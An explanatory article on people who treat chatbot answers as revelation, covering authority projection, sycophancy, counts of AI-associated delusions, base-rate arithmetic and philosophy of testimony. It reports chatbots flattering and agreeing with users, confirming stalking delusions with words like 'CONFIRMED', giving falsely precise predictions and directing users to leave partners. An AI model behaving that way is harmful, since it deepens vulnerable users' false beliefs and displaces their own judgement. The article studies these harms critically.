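# When people treat chatbot answers as revelation and act on them

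## What it means to treat a chatbot's answer as revelation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Replika are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Most people use them for everyday jobs such as drafting letters or writing code, but some come to regard a chatbot's answers as revelation, meaning messages from a divine, superhuman or otherwise privileged source that are therefore beyond ordinary checking. A few have harmed themselves or attacked other people while citing a chatbot's words. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that psychiatrists at King's College London and their colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports and found three recurring themes. People believed that they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, believed that the chatbot was sentient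 or divine, or formed a romantic or other attachment to it.

### One question, asked four ways

In an invented example, Maria has a job offer in another city and asks a chatbot, "Should I take it?" The chatbot replies that the new job looks like the better choice, based on what she has described. The question and reply are the same in every row below, and only the rest of Maria's message changes.

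| How Maria's message goes on | What the chatbot is to her | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "Set out the costs on each side. I'll decide at the weekend." | A tool | None |
| "You're the expert on salaries, so I'll go with your view on the pay." | An adviser | Mild |
| "You know better than I do. You were right about the flat, and about Tom. Just tell me." | A judge above her | Moderate |
| "I submit to your wisdom. Do I have your blessing to go?" | A divine voice | Severe |

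The levels come from Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They use "authority projection" to mean placing the chatbot's judgement above one's own. At "none", the user treats the chatbot as a tool or a peer and disagrees with it freely. At "mild", the user occasionally grants it authority in a particular field. At "moderate", the user regularly puts its judgement first, and at "severe", the user treats it as a "sovereign or divine authority".

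Sharma and colleagues base the rating on the user's wording, asking whether the message could be rephrased as "your judgment supersedes mine". Someone who asks for help with twenty decisions but never calls the chatbot's judgement superior shows dependency. Someone who carries out every suggestion without comment is delegating. Opening a request with "you are an expert lawyer" is only a way of getting better output. A moderate rating also normally requires a pattern over several messages, which is why Maria mentions the flat and Tom. However, a single confident statement about something as serious as medical treatment can be enough.

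The top level, severe authority projection, covers more than religious language. Users in that group called Claude "goddess" or "Archangel Michael", but also "Master" and "Daddy", and some asked its permission to go to sleep. The group also includes some role-play, so a severe rating doesn't establish that the user meant what they wrote. Authority projection is also not a harm in itself. Patients treat doctors as authorities, usually with good reason. Sharma and colleagues class authority projection as an "amplifying factor", a circumstance that may make harm more likely.

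In these examples the user gives the chatbot its exalted role, but a product can also be designed with that role. Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) distinguished between a program that depicts a deity and one that makes the deity appear to speak or give guidance. Several objected to a machine imitating the experience of a divine encounter, though they did not reject all images. One man objected to personal advice in particular, arguing that a chatbot cannot have the relationship with a devotee that makes such advice legitimate.

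### How a chatbot produces its answers

A language model extends a piece of text by calculating how likely each possible next fragment is, selecting one, adding it and repeating the process. Developers first pretrain the model to predict what comes next in news articles, computer code, forum conversations and much else. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the pretrained model to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. To predict dialogue and fiction well, the model must be able to write lines for all sorts of characters. Developers turn it into a chatbot by formatting the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's side.

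*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the technical version of this argument, compares the assistant that the user talks to with a character in a story that the model generates. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of chatbot behaviour but less sure that it explains all of it, since later training might, for example, add goals beyond producing plausible text. If the account is broadly right, a chatbot can produce a solemn declaration such as "I have chosen you" without a hidden speaker behind it. Human writing is full of prophets, oracles and awakening machines, and after a long conversation on those themes the model is likely to continue in their style.

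Post-training then shapes the character. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses. They then score the model's answers to a prompt using a set of reward signals, and update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In one common method, the score comes from a second model trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer.

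OpenAI rewards its models for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, but these goals can conflict. People who rate a reply on the spot know whether it pleased them, but not whether they will be glad of it in a year. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was so sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy) that the company began withdrawing it within days.

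No step in this process gives a model private access to a stranger's thoughts, Maria's future or the will of a god. It can still write about all of them in the same confident tone it uses for the boiling point of water. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) suggests that people who understand this may be less inclined to look up to a chatbot, but its author calls the idea speculative and knows of no direct evidence for it.

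### Compared with a book, a search engine and a horoscope

People have long taken guidance from texts that were not written for them individually. A book has the same words for every reader. A traditional search engine returns a list of pages by different writers, who may contradict one another. A newspaper horoscope gives one vague paragraph to everybody born under the same sign, and each reader interprets it to fit their own life.

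A chatbot composes an answer to the person's own question, often in the person's vocabulary, and responds to any objections. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that long conversations of this kind on difficult subjects can produce a compelling feeling of connection with another conscious being. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who led the King's College review, compares chatbots with radios, satellites and implanted chips, which have all featured in delusions. The mere idea of those technologies was enough for a delusion, whereas a chatbot takes part in the conversation.

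A chatbot is also always available. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied people in China who use chatbots to tell fortunes. Older fortune-telling apps mostly delivered fixed readings from a menu, whereas a chatbot lets the user ask follow-up questions and repeat the reading at no cost. Some users keep adding context and rewording until they get the reading they want, according to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite. Others check a reading by asking the same question several times or putting it to several chatbots. That check is weaker than it looks, since different chatbots learn from overlapping text and the user tends to frame the question the same way for each. Sharma and colleagues found users who believed they were cosmic beings and cited agreement from other AI systems as further evidence.

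Some of a chatbot's credibility comes from the label "AI", before any conversation starts. In an experiment reported in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their own investing. Each participant saw some attributed to AI, some to astrology and some to personality psychology. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI predictions about 0.7 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those attributed to personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and participants rated favourable predictions 1.2 points more valid than unfavourable ones.

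Memory is the newest difference. ChatGPT could save individual facts about a user from April 2024, and a year later it began drawing on past chats in the background, through a process described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported an improved version on 4 June 2026. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, considers the ability to remember the most important advance in these products. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography without naming any equipment, and the reply names the camera, housing and both lamps the user already owns. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but someone who never looks at it, or has forgotten the old conversation, could easily mistake such a reply for uncanny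 insight. That mistake is more serious when the reply is about a dead parent or a private fear than when it is about a camera.

### Four things that "believing the chatbot" can mean

Accounts of these cases often say that someone "believed the chatbot". That can mean the person relied on a wrong answer, deferred to the chatbot's judgement, believed it was a privileged source, or had a delusion. Each of these can occur without the others.

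The most ordinary case is relying on a wrong answer. A traveller asks a chatbot about visa rules, gets last year's, and has to turn back at the airport. He would have dropped the answer if he had seen the embassy's website, and he sees the chatbot as an ordinary source that made a mistake, like a misprinted timetable.

Deferring to a chatbot means letting its judgement replace one's own, even if the advice is sound. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the text it drafted and regretted it at once. Some said, "It wasn't me". They were complaining that the words were not their own, not that Claude had told them something false. The authority projection scale registers only what users put into words, so it misses unspoken deference.

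The Chinese fortune-telling studies come close to showing that people can believe a source is special without deferring to it. For *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts and interviewed 20 users. The readings rarely changed what people already believed or had decided, although some reported small adjustments in behaviour. Users wanted comfort more than accurate prediction, and filtered what they were told. Many were clearly half-joking, so it is hard to say how special they thought the source was. But among the commenters Li and colleagues studied who took a clear position, more leaned towards thinking the readings accurate than not. Such a belief draws on a long tradition of divination, so it is not a delusion under the usual definition, which excludes beliefs that a person's culture or religion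 explains.

Spiritual trust in AI is not unusual in the United States. The research firm Barna polled 1,514 American adults in November 2025, and 30 per cent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, Christianity Daily reported. The question is comparative, so a person with a low opinion of pastors could agree without trusting AI much. Trust also coexisted with caution, as 83 per cent of practising Christians in Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) worried that AI would misinterpret scripture.

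A delusion, in brief, is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. It can form without a chatbot. For example, a man convinced that a satellite is following him may use ChatGPT only to correct the spelling in his letters of complaint. If it suggests another explanation, he may decide that it is part of the plot, so he has a delusion but does not defer to the chatbot. The term "AI-associated delusion" means a delusion that began or worsened during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

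The four can occur together, sometimes after an ordinary start. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) began by discussing mental health and personal problems and came to believe that the chatbot was omniscient and sacred. Another began, much as Maria did, by asking for career advice. The conversations drifted towards spiritual life and romance, and the user was soon planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. The remedy depends on which of the four a person has reached. Showing the traveller the embassy's page solves his problem, but the man with the satellite has already seen many pages like it, so another is unlikely to help.

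### The part an answer plays in a harmful act

When someone does harm, such as harassing a neighbour, and cites a chatbot, the answer may have given them the idea, strengthened an idea they already had, or served as a justification afterwards.

In one version he had only been annoyed by noise, until a chatbot introduced the idea that the neighbour was trying to drive him out and told him that he had to confront her. Sharma and colleagues found Claude giving similar directives in milder matters. It told users that they must leave a partner or block someone, and in tarot readings it gave instructions such as "stop waiting".

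In another version he was already sure she was spying on him, and the chatbot agreed. In conversations of this type in the Claude data, users began by saying they suspected they were being watched or stalked, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users came back with a larger theory.

A person may also act first and then ask the chatbot whether he was right. Sharma and colleagues describe people who used Claude's verdicts on others to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and institutions. When actions escalate like this, justifying one can also encourage the next.

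Whether a chatbot's answer caused an act depends partly on the role it played. If the answer supplied the idea, the person might never have acted without it. If it strengthened an existing belief, the person might have acted anyway, perhaps later or in a milder way. If the person only found the answer afterwards and used it as a justification, it cannot have caused the act. A person could say "the chatbot told me to" in all three cases, so the order of events in the chat log is better evidence than that statement.

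The results of Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot more often strengthens a user's false belief than supplies it. Where conversations risked distorting a user's picture of reality, Claude had usually endorsed something the user brought to it and had seldom invented the falsehood. But the researchers examined conversations one at a time, so an idea that looks like the user's own may have come from the chatbot in an earlier conversation. The finding also concerns beliefs in general, and very few of those conversations led to any detectable act.

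## How often it happens and how good the evidence is

In the available counts, chatbots appear to reinforce delusions in only a small share of conversations and psychiatric patients. In one week of conversations with Claude, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At a large American medical centre, researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in about one mental health patient in 7,700. With hundreds of millions of users, even rates this low could affect many people, but nobody has yet established how many of them would have become ill anyway.

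### What each kind of evidence can show

There is little research on the subject. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, only seven of them mainly about psychosis. Much of what people know about these cases comes from courts, newspapers and chatbot companies. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they can establish about one person's case. The order would be quite different for judging how common such cases are.

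| Evidence | What happened to one person | How common it is | Whether the chatbot caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court finding | Strong, because both sides can test the evidence | Nothing | Only if the court had to decide it |
| Clinical case report | Strong on the illness, weaker on the chats | Nothing | Little |
| Donated chat log | Strong on the conversation, weak on the rest of the person's life | Nothing | Little, though it shows what came first |
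| Search of health records | Fair, if staff wrote it down | A rough minimum among patients | Little |
| Lawsuit | One side's account | Nothing | An untested claim |
| Press account | Varies, and often the user's or family's version | Nothing | Little |
| Platform-wide classification | Very little | The best available figure for conversations | Little |
| Simulation | Nothing, as no real user takes part | Nothing | How a chatbot replies, but not how the reply affects anyone |

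In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin and encouraged his plan, according to Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), an interview with the psychiatrist John Torous. The records are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not necessarily of whether he would have gone to the castle without it, because a criminal court can convict someone without deciding that.

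Doctors who write a case report have usually examined the patient. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then to discuss deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

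The man had no personal or family history of mental illness, and Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often begins in early adulthood, and people who are becoming manic tend to sleep less and talk more, so his intense chatbot use may have been partly a symptom. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it attributes his manic episode to substance use.

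Shah and Morrin had excerpts from the chats, which doctors often lack. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients say that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Donated chat logs fill that gap, but people are more likely to donate them when something has gone wrong. The study of 19 users' logs described in Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) therefore cannot show how often things go wrong.

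Lawyers may quote the same kind of log in a lawsuit, but they choose the passages, and their claim about cause is only an allegation until a court rules. Press accounts such as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* depend heavily on what users tell reporters. Torous warned in the Harvard interview that media reports may leave out medical background, such as a family history of schizophrenia. Support groups such as the Human Line Project also collect accounts from users and families. The number a group receives depends on how many people have heard of it, so a rising total may reflect publicity as much as harm.

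Simulations are at the bottom of the table, but they are the most controlled test of how chatbots behave. Researchers send several models the same invented messages and score the replies. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. Such results go out of date when a company changes its model.

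### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest count comes from Sharma and colleagues, who took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

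One scale measured "reality distortion potential", meaning how likely a conversation was to give the user false beliefs about the world. A severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. In an example from the rating instructions, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon with 85 per cent accuracy and wants to invest their life savings. The chatbot replies that this "could be a genuine edge". Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play.

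Opus rated 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or about 1,140, as severe. In 0.048 per cent, or about 720, it found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. Some users had ended relationships, moved away or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. Opus also looked for these signs in conversations it had rated as moderate, so some of the 720 may not be among the 1,140.

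The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. A product used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate than Claude even if it replied in the same way.

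To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched the person exactly on 74 per cent of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96 per cent, which is respectable for such a subjective judgement. But Opus rated only about 1 per cent of the conversations that passed the first screen as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 per cent of harmless conversations, the mistakes could account for nearly the whole figure. A check of 50 conversations is far too small to rule this out.

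Other errors lower the count. In a separate test, the first screen discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. A user who acts on a false belief may also never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think 0.048 per cent is probably a lower bound, though they warn against treating any of their rates as precise.

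The rates are also per conversation, not per person, and someone in a delusional spiral may have dozens of conversations in a week. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion if its rate matched Claude's. They expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots.

### Agreement, authority and approval

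Sharma and colleagues sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 groups and looked at how the distortion arose in each. They found that Claude endorsed users' false beliefs more often than it invented them. After endorsement, the most common mechanism was false precision, where Claude gave a specific answer to a question that nobody could answer specifically. The rating instructions include the example of a confident prediction that a man "will break within 7–10 days".

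The chatbots rarely made up facts outright, so one that never did could still mislead people in most of these ways. Checking the facts would not help much either, because the claims were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which the user can't look up.

Authority projection was much rarer than vulnerability, which was severe in about one conversation in 300. But authority projection and emotional attachment had the two strongest links with actual harm. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the more authority the user gave Claude, the more often there were signs that the distortion had happened.

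Deference may well make people more likely to adopt a false belief, but someone who already has the belief may also defer to the chatbot because nobody else agrees with them. The same model also rated both the deference and the belief from the same text. A user who writes "you know better than me" is probably also more likely to write "I did what you said", while a more reserved user leaves no evidence of either.

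Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Sharma and colleagues found a higher share of thumbs-up than average where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, and also where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, which they often regretted. People apparently object when they notice the harm, but someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. The ratings are limited evidence because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

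In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe ratings became more common during 2025, especially from about June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. The people giving feedback may have changed. Also, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, users would have had fewer of them to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the data.

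User approval matters because it can shape the preference models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage a chatbot to take over users' judgement. They had Claude write 360 test conversations designed to elicit this behaviour, for instance by asking for a moral verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus marked the replies that showed the behaviour. The preference model was then used to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. If it tended to score the marked replies higher, they would have been selected more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. Training with this preference model would therefore probably neither encourage the behaviour much nor remove it. However, Opus's marking was somewhat inconsistent, and real users may write quite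 different messages.

None of these results proves that Claude caused anyone's false belief. Sharma and colleagues observed conversations that people had chosen to have, and they couldn't know what the same people would have believed without them. They also couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next or see anyone's medical history. The preference-model test was an experiment, but it tested replies and had no human participants.

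### Counts from OpenAI and from hospitals

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or roughly 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note in *An Echo Chamber of One* that nobody outside the company has validated the figure and that it may include psychosis unrelated to AI. For example, it might include a woman who hears voices and asks ChatGPT about the side effects of her medication, even if the reply is accurate and helpful. Sharma and colleagues' figure for Claude is similar, at 0.076 per cent, but it counts conversations in which the chatbot endorsed or supplied something false, rather than people who showed signs of illness.

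Hospital records have the advantage of including a diagnosis. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The study covered 54,000 patients, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and the researchers judged that 38 of these patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

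Staff have little reason to write down that a patient used ChatGPT to find a recipe, so 38 out of 126 probably overstates how common potentially harmful use is among patients who use chatbots. The 126 patients are about 0.2 per cent of the 54,000, which is surely far below the share who use chatbots, so most use must have gone unrecorded. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes that describe potentially harmful use. Chatbots may be doing more harm, but more patients using them, or more doctors asking about them, would also produce an increase.

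In a larger count published in October 2026, Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is close to the Danish figure for worsened delusions, which works out at about 0.02 per cent. The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64 per cent of the Vanderbilt cases and had rarely set off new ones. Of the 28 patients, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis.

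The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also describes 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use appeared neutral. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Counting every patient with psychosis and a delusion about AI could have doubled the study's figure.

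Twenty-four of the 28 chatbot-linked cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its sycophancy. The model may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The months after the release made up about 57 per cent of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen there if they had been spread evenly. Chatbot use was also growing and doctors were hearing more about the problem, which could explain some or all of the other eight.

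### How many cases coincidence would produce

Psychosis is much older than chatbots, and some people will develop it while using one whatever the chatbot does. To estimate how many, suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 have a first episode of psychosis each year. That rate is an assumption, as are the other rates in this calculation, and the true one varies with age and country. For ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, it gives:

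800,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 first episodes a year

Nearly 4,000 users a week, or about 200,000 a year, would become psychotic for the first time even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. If 2 per cent of them (4,000 people) had been using ChatGPT for hours a day, and a relative or doctor found long conversations about the delusion in a tenth of those cases, there would be 400 striking cases a year, each with a chat log to show a reporter. A few hundred such stories therefore can't by themselves show that chatbots cause psychosis.

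If one user in 100 has an illness that can cause psychosis or mania, that is 8 million people. The 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate would be 7 per cent of them, and it is quite plausible that this many would have symptoms in a given week even if chatbots played no part.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of a first episode by 5 per cent, it would cause 10,000 extra cases a year. But a clinic that normally saw 100 new patients with psychosis a year would see 105, which is well within the usual variation. Torous told Harvard that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but that it never came. He considers it very rare for AI to trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it. One clinic's experience is some evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a 5 per cent rise.

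### What would show an excess

The most direct test would compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't. At the assumed rate, a million people in each group would have about 250 first episodes a year. Chance could hardly explain 400 episodes among the heavy users, but it could easily explain 275, because two groups of that size will often differ by 25 cases by luck alone. We could learn almost nothing from a study of 10,000 people, because only two or three cases a year would be expected.

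Even a result of 400 against 250 would not prove that chatbots were responsible, because people who are becoming ill may turn to them more. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers". Researchers would therefore have to measure chatbot use before the first symptoms appeared, and compare people of similar age, drug use and family history. Sleep is harder to account for, because lost sleep can help to trigger psychosis and some people lose sleep by staying up all night with a chatbot. If researchers compared only people who slept equally well, they would miss any harm that chatbots cause by keeping people awake.

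A company could avoid many of these problems with a randomised experiment. OpenAI, for example, could give a randomly chosen half of its users a version of ChatGPT that agreed with them less readily. A clear difference in delusions between the two halves would very probably be due to the version. This would show whether agreement matters, but not how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

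Counting first episodes would also miss many cases like those at Vanderbilt, where the chatbot usually made existing symptoms worse. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow people who already have symptoms or a diagnosis and compare the rates of relapse and hospital admission between heavy chatbot users and the rest.

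## When a chatbot's statement is a reason to believe something

Most of what people know about history, medicine or last night's football comes from what other people tell them. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, a term that covers a stranger's directions as well as a witness's evidence in court. Relying on a chatbot looks much the same and is often just as sensible. To tell when it is sensible, we need some idea of why it is reasonable to believe other people.

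Suppose Ben is in a pub one evening and wants to know when the last train home leaves. A stranger at the next table says "10.40", so Ben orders another drink. He would probably have done the same if a chatbot had told him. Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe the stranger, and some of their reasons don't apply to the chatbot.

### Why Ben may believe the stranger

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust testimony only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. People remember things fairly well, mostly incline to the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. If we hadn't learned this from experience, Hume thought, we would have no reason to believe anybody. Ben, for example, has learned from years of dealing with people that they seldom make up train times.

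Hume's modern followers think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If Ben notices that the stranger is reading last year's timetable, he has a defeater. If he then sees that the times haven't changed since, he has defeated it and may believe "10.40" again.

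The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what other people have told them. Even when we do check, we usually compare one person's word with another's, so we are still relying on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability, since a friend may be an excellent source on her own taste in music but a poor one on politics. Some followers of Hume therefore ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject.

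That version suits chatbots because it requires only that the statements tend to match the facts, whatever produces them. But Ben needs experience with chatbots, and what he knows about human memory and shame doesn't help him here. Ten correct answers about trains do help, but they give him very little reason to trust the same chatbot about his marriage.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought we begin by trusting. In the *Inquiry* reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching natural tendencies, to speak the truth and to believe what others say. Even great liars tell the truth most of the time, he says, because people lie only for a purpose, just as they take medicine only for a purpose. He argues that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but small children believe everything and learn to doubt as they grow up.

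Coady also defended trust by default. One of his arguments is roughly that we could never have learned what people's words mean if their reports had not usually been true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls this the argument from comprehensibility. On this approach, Ben needs no evidence about the stranger as long as he has no unanswered reason to doubt what the stranger says. Some philosophers add that he must stay alert for such reasons.

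Reid's reasoning only half applies to a chatbot. People still tend to believe what they are told, and fluent English probably triggers that tendency whatever its source. It is less certain that a chatbot has the matching tendency to tell the truth. It learns from text by people who were mostly being truthful, but its training also rewards answers that users like. Believing what one is told by default, which is safe among people, may therefore be too trusting with chatbots, especially on subjects where the true answer is unwelcome.

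According to the assurance view, as Nickel describes it, we can gain knowledge from people because, when they tell us something, they assure us that it's true. On this view, the stranger vouches for the time and invites Ben to rely on him. If the train left at 10.10, Ben has a right to complain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Richard Moran and Benjamin McMyler take that right as a sign that an assurance isn't just another piece of evidence. A chatbot will apologise if Ben complains, but nobody gave him their word. He may have a grievance against the company, though no one there told him a time. If the assurance view is right, a chatbot's "I promise" adds nothing, and Ben has to rely on the kind of evidence Hume wanted.

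Jennifer Lackey argued that listeners can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't believe what they say. In her best-known example, a creationist teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't accept them. She teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey concluded that the children know this even though Stella doesn't, because a listener's knowledge depends on whether the statement is reliable.

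Lackey also thinks the hearer needs some grounds for trusting the source. Suppose aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and seems to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt it but no reason to believe it either, so Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational. In Ben's case, the chatbot has to be reliable about trains, and he must have at least some grounds for thinking it is. Either condition can fail without the other. The traveller who got last year's visa rules may have had decent grounds for trusting a source that was wrong, while someone who trusts a chatbot because it called them chosen has no grounds even if its next answer happens to be right.

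### Witness, thermometer or something new

Stella's example seems to allow chatbots to testify, since they can produce reliable statements whether or not they believe anything. Lackey nevertheless reserves testimony for persons, and most philosophers agree. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) traces this view to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to tell somebody something, be answerable for whether it is true, and be able to betray trust rather than merely fail. Fricker, for example, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". She still accepts that a passenger can reasonably believe them, so calling a statement fake testimony doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to believe it.

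Other philosophers count machine output as testimony. Christopher Green argues that a hearer may do exactly the same thing with a machine's statement as with a person's, understanding the same sentence with the same abilities and coming to believe the same thing. If Green is right, whether Ben is justified depends, as with human testimony, on how reliable the source is and how well he can tell true statements from false ones. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) shows how much difference the second factor can make. Suppose a chatbot is right in 60 statements out of 100, and its user judges correctly nine times in ten whether a statement is true. She accepts 54 of the 60 true statements and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the statements she accepts are true.

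If *a* is the chatbot's chance of being right and *b* is the user's chance of judging correctly, the share of her beliefs that are true is:

*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

The same formula shows what happens when the user's judgement is bad. Suppose the chatbot is right 90 times in 100, but she judges correctly only two times in ten, perhaps because she finds grand explanations convincing and dull ones suspicious. She accepts 18 true statements and 8 false ones, so nearly a third of what she believes is false, although only a tenth of what she read was. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users judge as well as the user in the first example. People learned to spot falsehood by dealing with other people, and a chatbot may not give the same signs.

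A chatbot might instead be an instrument, like a thermometer, in which case its sincerity doesn't matter. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable and the user has a proper basis for assuming so, such as a run of good readings or a recommendation. Iizuka thinks the instrument only has to be stable. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time, but they couldn't if it were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

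Iizuka used ChatGPT like a clock known to run fast when translating philosophy into Japanese. It kept using the wrong word for certain technical terms, so a translator who knew these errors could correct them. The same person can treat a chatbot as an instrument at one time and as a witness at another, and Iizuka thinks this attitude matters more than what the chatbot is. People who take its words at face value need it to be reliable, but those who interpret them can use an unreliable chatbot if they know how it goes wrong.

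Sycophancy makes a chatbot's answers harder to interpret, because the errors change with the user's mood and wording. Each answer depends partly on the world and partly on the user, who has little way to separate the two within one conversation.

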